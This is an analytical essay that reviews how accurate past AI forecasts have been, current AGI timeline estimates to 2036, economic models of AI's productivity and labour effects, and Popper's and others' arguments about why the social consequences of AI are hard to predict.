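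Some of the best forecasts came from people with a stake in AI. Hassabis was wrong about which company would succeed, but his date was off by only a couple of months. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the wave of mathematical results, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd put the chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

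In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He objects to people who now say that such results never mattered and pick a harder test. His complaint is fair, but the result may also show that mathematics was a poor test of general ability, since the models' abilities are so uneven. The researchers who predicted 2054 were about 28 years too late on mathematics, but their dates for AGI aren't necessarily 28 years too late as well.

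### Predictions that came too early

For most of AI's history, the famous forecasting errors were overestimates of progress. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the champion until 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and that deadline passed more than forty years ago.

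More recent predictions about whole occupations have also been too early. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. That year, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers, but they provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. LEAP's median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027. Mayland forecast 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and get permission city by city.

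AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, counts one success among the five it has settled. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and the site picks the most prominent claims. In one of the misses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic, the share passed 80% by May 2026, so he was wrong there by months. Todd found that such delays were typical, and that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen.

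The recent underestimates came mostly from outsiders and concerned self-contained tasks with checkable answers. The overestimates came mostly from people building the technology and concerned whole jobs, often in the physical world. AGI has something in common with both. Its definition usually leaves out physical work, which removes the problem that delayed driverless cars, but it covers everything a skilled person does at a desk, including work that nobody can score automatically.

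Outsiders' forecasts of the next year's benchmark scores have been too low for four years, even after earlier misses, so it is reasonable to adjust them upwards. The direction of error is much less predictable for AGI forecasts. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, and a group that has underestimated progress for several years may overcorrect just as progress slows.

### Smooth trends and sudden skills

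Forecasts also go wrong because a skill can appear suddenly even as a model's average error falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed to add three-digit numbers, while the largest version usually succeeded.

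Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if the whole answer is correct. If errors are independent, the score is

P(correct) = p^L.

With L = 10, raising p from 70% to 90% raises the score from 3% to 35%, and raising p to 98% raises it to 82%. The score can therefore stay near zero and then jump, even though p rises steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic scores mostly disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

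This explains many of the jumps but doesn't make them unimportant. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a proof with one false step is invalid and a program with one serious bug may be useless. Given this explanation, though, forecasters may be able to see a jump coming if they use a measure that changes more smoothly.

Later work supports this only in part. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This was true even with smooth metrics, so some jumps do not come from the scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They used the results to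 predict when larger models would acquire the ability without such training. In the best cases, this worked for models with up to four times as much training compute, which is about a year's warning at the current growth in compute of three- to fourfold a year.

METR's curve also shows how quickly a skill can arrive. With β = 0.7, each doubling of the time horizon adds 0.7 to the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length. Going from 10% to 90% success adds 4.4, so it takes about 6.3 doublings, or 44 months at seven months per doubling and 23 months at 3.6. At the faster rate, a model can go from usually failing at a task to usually succeeding within two years, even on a perfectly smooth trend. But it is hard to know where a task lies on the curve, and a problem like Navier–Stokes has no human completion time because nobody has solved it.

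### The accuracy of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the most detailed of the fast forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later.

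The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025, on all the quantitative measures combined, was about 65% as fast as predicted. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. AI was also speeding up research less than AI 2027 had assumed. But OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, and most of the qualitative predictions, such as useful but unreliable coding agents, were on schedule.

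In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to 70–90% of the predicted speed. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, since the group had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also judged that one of the story's main political predictions, that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort, had not come true. Both assessments are the group's own, and Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google is far less favourable.

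Even 65% is a good result for such an extreme forecast, because most people in early 2025 would have expected much less. But the predictions tested so far are the easier ones. The story's most important claim is that progress will speed up enormously once AI can do all the coding. Events in 2025 and 2026 could not test that claim directly.

The group now dates the first stage separately. It calls an AI an Automated Coder if the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up the company's engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that they now work 2 times as fast with AI, and assumes that this factor must reach 20 for an Automated Coder. He also assumes that the factor minus 1 doubles every five months. It would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of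 spring 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's speed-up, based on a METR study of programmers. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation takes about nine doublings and ends in 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

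### Current timelines

Under LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The question also requires most of the panel to agree that such a system exists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a chance of about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and roughly 15% by the end of 2036.

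Some people quote a higher figure from LEAP for an even earlier date, a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer by itself. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* argues that the announcement misreported the answers to that question, so the answers to the AGI question are a safer guide to what the panel thinks.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord collects several other forecasts from early 2026 and adds his own. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then, and his median is 2030. Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next and 13% to the one after, for a total of 76% by January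 2037.

Ord's median estimate is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it will arrive within five years. The economist Ege Erdil, who is well known for expecting longer timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord notes that a date twenty years away would have counted as a short timeline before ChatGPT.

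The scored forecasts cannot settle who is right. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that forecasters such as Lifland and Erdil can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by many years about AGI, because Erdil has less trust than Lifland in the scores as a guide to how much real work AI can do.

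### The probability by 2036

The table gives the chance that each forecast implies for the end of 2036. The figure for Erdil assumes that his uncertainty is spread around his median in the same proportions as Ord's.

| Forecast | Median | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts: better than strong professionals in every desk occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | about 15% |
| Erdil: full automation of remote work | 2045 | about 30% |
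| Ord: AI that doubles the rate of technological progress | 2038 | about 45% |
| Kokotajlo: as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 76% |

None of these milestones exactly matches premise 1's definition of AGI, which is easier to meet than LEAP's or Kokotajlo's. LEAP's 15% is therefore probably too low for AGI as premise 1 defines it, especially since the panel has repeatedly underestimated capabilities. Kokotajlo's 76% is harder to adjust. His stricter definition is a reason to raise it, but *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, and his group now says its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. A shortage of money or a government decision to slow AI down would make the actual date later.

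Anthropic made even faster predictions than Kokotajlo's, and they have fared worse. The company expected powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

A probability of around 40% for transformative AI by the end of 2036 seems reasonable, though the evidence is compatible with anything from 20% to 60%. Premise 2 requires a much lower probability. Even LEAP's 15% is above the 10% on which Karnofsky was willing to act. A critic who rejects the premise on the basis of forecasts therefore has to argue that the median expert greatly overestimates AI progress, although the median expert has usually underestimated it on the capabilities scored so far.

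## How large the economic effects could be

Premise 3, that AI's effects on society would be large, needs separate evidence because a capability changes the economy only when people use it. Economists disagree about how long adoption will take, and their estimates of the resulting productivity gain differ by more than a factor of ten.

### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms then have to adopt those products, which may require new kinds of organisation, new social norms and new laws if adoption is to be wide. Each of these steps can only happen so fast, so even a sudden jump in capability would affect the economy gradually.

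Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes could cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to catch in testing. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. Regulators' efforts to prevent such failures add further delay.

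Even where mistakes do little harm, people have to change how they work. Much of what people in an organisation know is not written down, so AI developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

The best-known precedent is the electric dynamo, which the economic historian Paul David studied in 1990. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but *Engines of Power* (2021) dates their full effect on manufacturing productivity to the 1920s. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

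In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. At first, owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved them little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, different training and more independence for workers. It also required cheap power from central stations, which depended on the steam turbine. Many owners waited, because it made no sense to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked.

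A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory with one big motor.

### Whether AI will spread faster

AI has reached people much faster than electricity did. By 2025, 40% of American employees used it at work, twice the share of two years earlier, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. It runs on computers and networks that people already have, and they can use it by typing or speaking. The lag between a technology and its benefits may also have been shrinking before AI. The IMF (2025) notes that productivity gains from computing were larger and came faster than those from steam, though many economists at the time found the computing gains disappointing.

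But many people who use AI use it very little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that almost a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

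The last example also counts against them, because a better product removed that obstacle almost at once. The use of reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically.

A stronger argument for fast change is that AI might help with its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues describe how it could learn on the job and adapt to how each organisation works, while competition between firms and countries would push everyone to adopt it quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are obvious. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

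Each side seems right about different obstacles. Connecting AI to a firm's databases, documenting its procedures and redesigning its workflows are mostly cognitive work, so an AI that can do skilled office work could do much of it. But it can't change the law or accept legal liability. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, and established ones don't have to wait for a building to wear out before they reorganise. So a much shorter lag than electricity's seems likely in software, advertising and finance, but less likely in medicine or construction.

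Slow adoption would not hold back attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a May 2026 post in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

### The task formula

In 2024, Acemoglu published an estimate of how much AI would add to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published another. They used the same formula, an application of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978:

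gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If tasks that make up 10% of the economy become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 2%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
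| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI will affect 20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy. Labour is 53.5% of the cost of a task, so a 27% saving on labour reduces the total cost by 27% × 53.5% ≈ 14.4%. The gain in TFP is therefore 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. American TFP has grown by roughly 1% a year since the Second World War, so the difference would be hard to notice.

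Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would affect 30% of the economy (60% × 50%) and reduce costs there by about 22.8% (40% × 57%). Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, which would raise the normal growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) by about two-thirds.

The largest part of the gap comes from the share of tasks exposed to AI. If Acemoglu had used 60% instead of 20%, his estimate would have been 2.0%. If he had also used Aghion and Bunel's figure for the share of tasks that are profitable to automate, it would have been 4.3%. The disagreement is mainly about what AI can do and how cheaply firms can use it, which are the inputs that better models are most likely to change. Acemoglu took his figure for the profitable share, 23%, from a study of computer vision, where firms often have to pay for a specialised system.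 Many firms can use a language model without building anything comparable.

The formula is also an approximation that works best for small changes. It counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. Acemoglu concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). This is reasonable for AI that resembles the models of 2024, but his inputs don't describe AGI.

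### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a more complete model around a similar formula. It divides the economy into tasks that either workers or capital can perform. AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. The gain in TFP is roughly

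0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of labour's tasks that AI affects, and d is how often people or firms actually use AI for them. The last term, a, is the natural logarithm of the productivity gain when they do, so a = 0.45 means 57% more output for the same cost. With m = 30%, d = 40% and a = 0.45, TFP rises by about 3.2%.

GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because automation shifts work from people to machines, and investors respond by building more machines. The workers these machines replace have to look for jobs, mostly in other occupations. A software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, so unemployment rises. Wages in cognitive occupations also fall relative to other wages, but only gradually.

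All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026. The table shows each scenario's assumptions for the start of 2030 and its results.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
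| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth, which would be 2% without it. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and income per person grows fast enough to double every five years if that pace is sustained. Over the past century, it has doubled about every 35 years.

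The extreme scenario would also change who receives income. Labour would receive 45% of an economy that was 32% larger, almost exactly the same amount as without AI, so the owners of capital would get the whole gain. Cognitive workers' wages would be 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations would be 34% higher because those workers would be relatively scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP could restore cognitive workers' lost income. That is roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, the main American programmes for pensions and older people's healthcare. They know of no precedent for transfers that large in response to technological change.

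Some of these results depend on assumptions unrelated to AI. If investors expand the capital stock slowly, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9% lower than without AI. If they can expand it without limit at the current rate of return, the average wage is 30% higher. AI that raises productivity less can also reduce workers' total income. In one version of the model, AI's reach and usefulness match the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as aggressively as in the extreme one, and capital is slow to expand. GDP rises by 7.2%, but total labour income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of that gain.

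Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but we can calculate from their starting point how fast AI use would have to grow in each one. They estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026 and that people used it for about 10% of the work in them, which puts AI's share of all tasks at 1.4%. That share would have to double about every 28 months to reach the modest scenario's 4% by the start of 2030. It would have to double every 14 months in the substantial scenario and every nine or ten months in the extreme one.

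By the same measure, Acemoglu's estimate looks too low. AI's share of tasks would reach the 4.6% he estimated after fewer than two more doublings, and his ten-year period has about eight years left. His definitions differ slightly, but the comparison suggests AI use would have to stall for him to be right.

The extreme scenario is harder to judge. The time horizons of the best public models have been doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, but the scenario also requires firms to trust AI with much more of their work, and 90% of that use would have to replace a worker. The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, belongs to a company that sells AI to businesses, which is a reason to question whether the range is too high. But the model leaves out robots, which could make the effects larger than in the extreme scenario. It also leaves out the drop in spending that would follow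 if millions of people lost their jobs, which could make growth much slower and unemployment worse.

In August 2026, the same team surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher in 2030. This result reflects public opinion rather than an expert forecast, and the answers varied widely. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

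### Tasks that AI cannot do

The standard objection to very large estimates is that most work depends on other work. A hospital with a perfect AI diagnostician still needs nurses, beds and surgeons, and the slowest part of the process limits how many patients the hospital can treat. Economists call tasks that depend on each other in this way complements, or weak links.

The price index in Korinek and colleagues' model shows how much this matters. If ω is a task's present share of spending and c is its future cost relative to today, then the cost of producing a unit of output, relative to today, is

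P = (Σ ω c^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, and it is 0.5 in the model. Suppose AI did for free the tasks that make up a share s of today's spending, while the cost of the other tasks stayed the same. Then P would fall to (1 − s)², and the economy could produce 1/(1 − s)² times as much with the same resources. Output would roughly double if s were 30% and quadruple if s were 50%. More powerful AI would then raise output further only if it could do more tasks.

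As a task becomes cheaper, it accounts for less of total spending, so further improvements matter less. Productivity on American farms, for example, rose enormously over the past century, and agriculture now makes up only about 1% of GDP. If farm productivity doubled again, the rest of the economy would barely change.

Bottlenecks limit AI's economic effects, but the limit may be very high. A fourfold increase in output over ten years would mean growth of almost 15% a year. The actual gain would be much smaller, because computing power costs money and workers would need time to move into the remaining tasks. But if AI will eventually do half of all work, bottlenecks alone do not show that its effects will be ordinary.

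The main question is how many tasks will remain for people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to work that AI cannot yet do, including work that does not exist today, as they have after earlier waves of automation. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) considers AI that comes close to mastering all cognitive work, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. In that case, people could still move to physical jobs and to jobs in which customers want a human, but not to new kinds of office work.

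### The argument for explosive growth

Today, doubling the number of machines without adding workers produces less than twice the output, and the number of workers grows slowly. If machines could do every task, including physical ones, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth, because the economy could use its output to build more machines.

In the simplest model of such an economy, output is Y = B × K, where K is the stock of machines and B is how much each unit of K produces in a year. If society invests a fraction i of its output, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, then

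growth rate = i × B − δ

Suppose the economy invests 25% of its output (i = 25%) and 5% of its capital wears out each year (δ = 5%). Korinek and colleagues assume that the American capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output, so each dollar of capital produces about $0.29 of output a year (B ≈ 0.29). Growth would then be only about 2% a year, so full automation does not by itself guarantee fast growth. If better technology tripled B, growth would be about 16% a year.

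Growth becomes explosive if the machines keep getting more productive. A larger economy can pay for more research, which raises the machines' productivity and therefore the growth rate itself. This extends the feedback loop in AI research to the whole economy. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that models of this kind can produce infinite output in a finite time. In practice, limits on energy and raw materials and the time needed to build factories would slow growth long before that.

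Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI would have a very small effect on research. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas was only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. But this is weak evidence against explosive growth, because their model leaves out the feedback that would cause it. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive but never automate additional tasks. The researchers say their estimate is probably a lower bound.

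The argument for explosive growth is sound if machines can do everything, but that would require much more than AGI. Cheap, capable robots would have to do the work of builders, miners and laboratory technicians, and factories would have to make enormous numbers of them. Explosive growth by 2036 is therefore much less likely than AGI by 2036. Premise 3 doesn't depend on explosive growth, since growth of 5% a year for a decade would also change society considerably.

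### Effects on jobs and productivity so far

AI has not yet had a clear effect on the economy as a whole, apart from companies' spending on building it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve, with most of the analysis completed in June. It found some effects on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but the effects on the labour market overall were small and mixed. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

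Building data centres has had more visible effects. Investment has surged, and prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen enough to push up headline inflation. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Even so, Carollo and colleagues think that AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reached a similar result. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI spread through workplaces. Workers' exposure to AI did not appear to be related to changes in employment or unemployment.

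The economist Alex Imas, however, argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that a large upward revision to the official productivity figures showed signs of gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues' explanation seems safer for now, because productivity growth began to rise too early for AI to have caused most of the increase.

A survey of American executives helps explain why gains on individual tasks have not yet shown up in aggregate figures. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. If that continues, the task formula will miss an important part of AI's effect because it counts only lower costs.

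Productivity may also follow what economists call a J-curve, stagnating or dipping while firms spend time and money on reorganising, then rising when the investment pays off. In related testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) said that gains on particular tasks become gains for the whole economy only after complementary investments. A J-curve could explain why the effects have been small so far, but the same explanation could be given for a technology that never raises productivity, so it needs support from later data.

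### What the data imply for 2036

Small effects in 2026 are compatible with all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. Their formula puts AI's total contribution to total factor productivity by mid-2026 at 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × a, which is about 0.25% to 0.4% with their starting values for a (0.30 to 0.45). Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons, so economists could not expect to detect it reliably.

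Financial markets have reacted much more strongly to AI than output and employment have, as the Federal Reserve (2026) noted in July. Investors may be anticipating effects that will appear later, or they may be wrong. The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so figures for 2028 and 2029 should be far more informative than earlier ones. If AI's share of work keeps growing but productivity still shows no effect by then, the case for slow change will be much stronger.

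The effects by 2036 will depend heavily on when AGI arrives, if it does. Even if AI improved only modestly from here, it could raise output by several per cent as more firms learned to use it, an effect closer to the internet's than to the industrial revolution's. If AGI arrived around 2030, it would have about six years to spread, which is probably enough to transform much office work but not to rebuild every industry. If it arrived in 2035, most of its economic effects would come after 2036. The probability of an economic transformation by 2036 must therefore be lower than the roughly 40% chance that the necessary AI will exist by then.

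The experts on LEAP's panel also expect a large effect, though over a longer period. In 2025, they compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies, and the median expert chose "technology of the century", a category that includes electricity and the automobile. This category corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle grade of transformation, one below that of the industrial revolution. Electricity took about fifty years to have its full effect on manufacturing, whereas 2040 is only eighteen years after the release of ChatGPT.

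## Why effects on society are hard to predict

Someone who knew what GDP would be in 2036 would still not know who held power by then, or whether there had been a major war. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, grouped the possible lasting effects of AI into five areas:

- **Science.** AI could automate parts of research, as AlphaFold 2 did for the structure of proteins. Faster research might slow ageing or provide clean energy, but it might also make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer.
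- **Cooperation.** AI could help countries understand each other and write disarmament agreements they can rely on. It could also make war more likely, for instance by locating hidden nuclear launch sites or giving a false warning of an attack.
- **Power.** People with access to the best AI would gain influence, and wealth might become more concentrated. But faster growth could also lift many people out of poverty.
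- **Knowledge.** AI could help people reason and solve problems together, or make it harder for them to find out what is true.
- **Values.** AI could affect which values guide humanity's future. If countries and companies cannot cooperate, competition forces them to spend resources on keeping up with rivals instead of on what they care about.

Clarke and Whittlestone think each area could go well or badly. There are several separate reasons to doubt that anyone can predict which.

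### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. He was attacking theories such as Marx's, which claim to have found laws of historical development. His argument was roughly this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover.
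3. So nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods.

The second step seems plausible because anyone who could predict the full content of a discovery would already have made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper also claimed to have a logical proof that no predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

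Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that "future knowledge" is unknown today simply because the term means things nobody knows yet, and that this definition doesn't show there will be any. This is logically correct but makes little practical difference, since the same article expects unforeseen discoveries to keep influencing history. Its more important objection is that we can know something about the future without knowing everything about it. For example, some people early in the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one.

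Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under specified conditions (McDonough, 2021, *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*), but he rejected unconditional prediction over long periods. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions, which is not true of human society.

He also warned against confusing trends with laws, because a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. METR's doubling time is such a trend. But simply extending trends can be useful, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

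If AI speeds up research, Popper's argument applies to shorter periods. If science went ten times as fast, a forecaster looking two years ahead would have to allow for as many unknown discoveries as one looking twenty years ahead today. The effects on society would not speed up as much, because people would still need time to adopt the discoveries, and forecasters could use that time to anticipate some of the effects.

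### Forecasts that change behaviour

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about people can change the outcome. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the biblical example of Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants repented, and the city survived. McDonough suggests that Marx's work may have had a similar effect, since capitalists could read it and change their practices to prevent a revolution. Forecasts about AI can make the predicted outcome either less or more likely. A warning about AI-designed pathogens might lead governments to prevent them, while a prediction that AGI is inevitable might encourage companies to build it sooner.

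In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible for this reason. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed in 1954 that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of the forecast. If g(p) is the outcome after someone publishes the forecast p, the forecast is correct when

g(p) = p.

Suppose half of all translators would lose their jobs over ten years if nobody published a forecast. For each percentage point of job loss that a published forecast predicts, enough translators retrain to reduce the loss by 0.4 points, so a forecast of p% leads to a loss of g(p)%, where g(p) = 50 − 0.4p. A forecast of 50% would then lead to a loss of only 30%, but a forecast of about 35.7% would come true. At least one forecast will always be correct if p and g(p) both range from 0 to 100 and g is continuous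 (has no sudden jumps).

Policy often changes abruptly at a threshold. For example, a regulator might step in whenever a company's forecast risk of a serious cyberattack is 20% or more. If the risk is 30% without intervention and 5% with it, any forecast below 20% is too low and any forecast of 20% or above is too high, so no published forecast can be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that correct public forecasts may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecasts use a very narrow class of data.

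*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that forecasters can get around this by choosing their forecasts partly at random. In the cyberattack example, they could publish a figure just under 20% for a random 60% of companies and exactly 20% for the rest. The forecasts would be right on average, because the average risk would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. But they would be useless, because no company's own risk would be 20%. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of whether they are right on average and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

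His method also needs data from many similar cases, and its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. It could work for cyberattacks on companies, but not for the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

### Interactions and feedback

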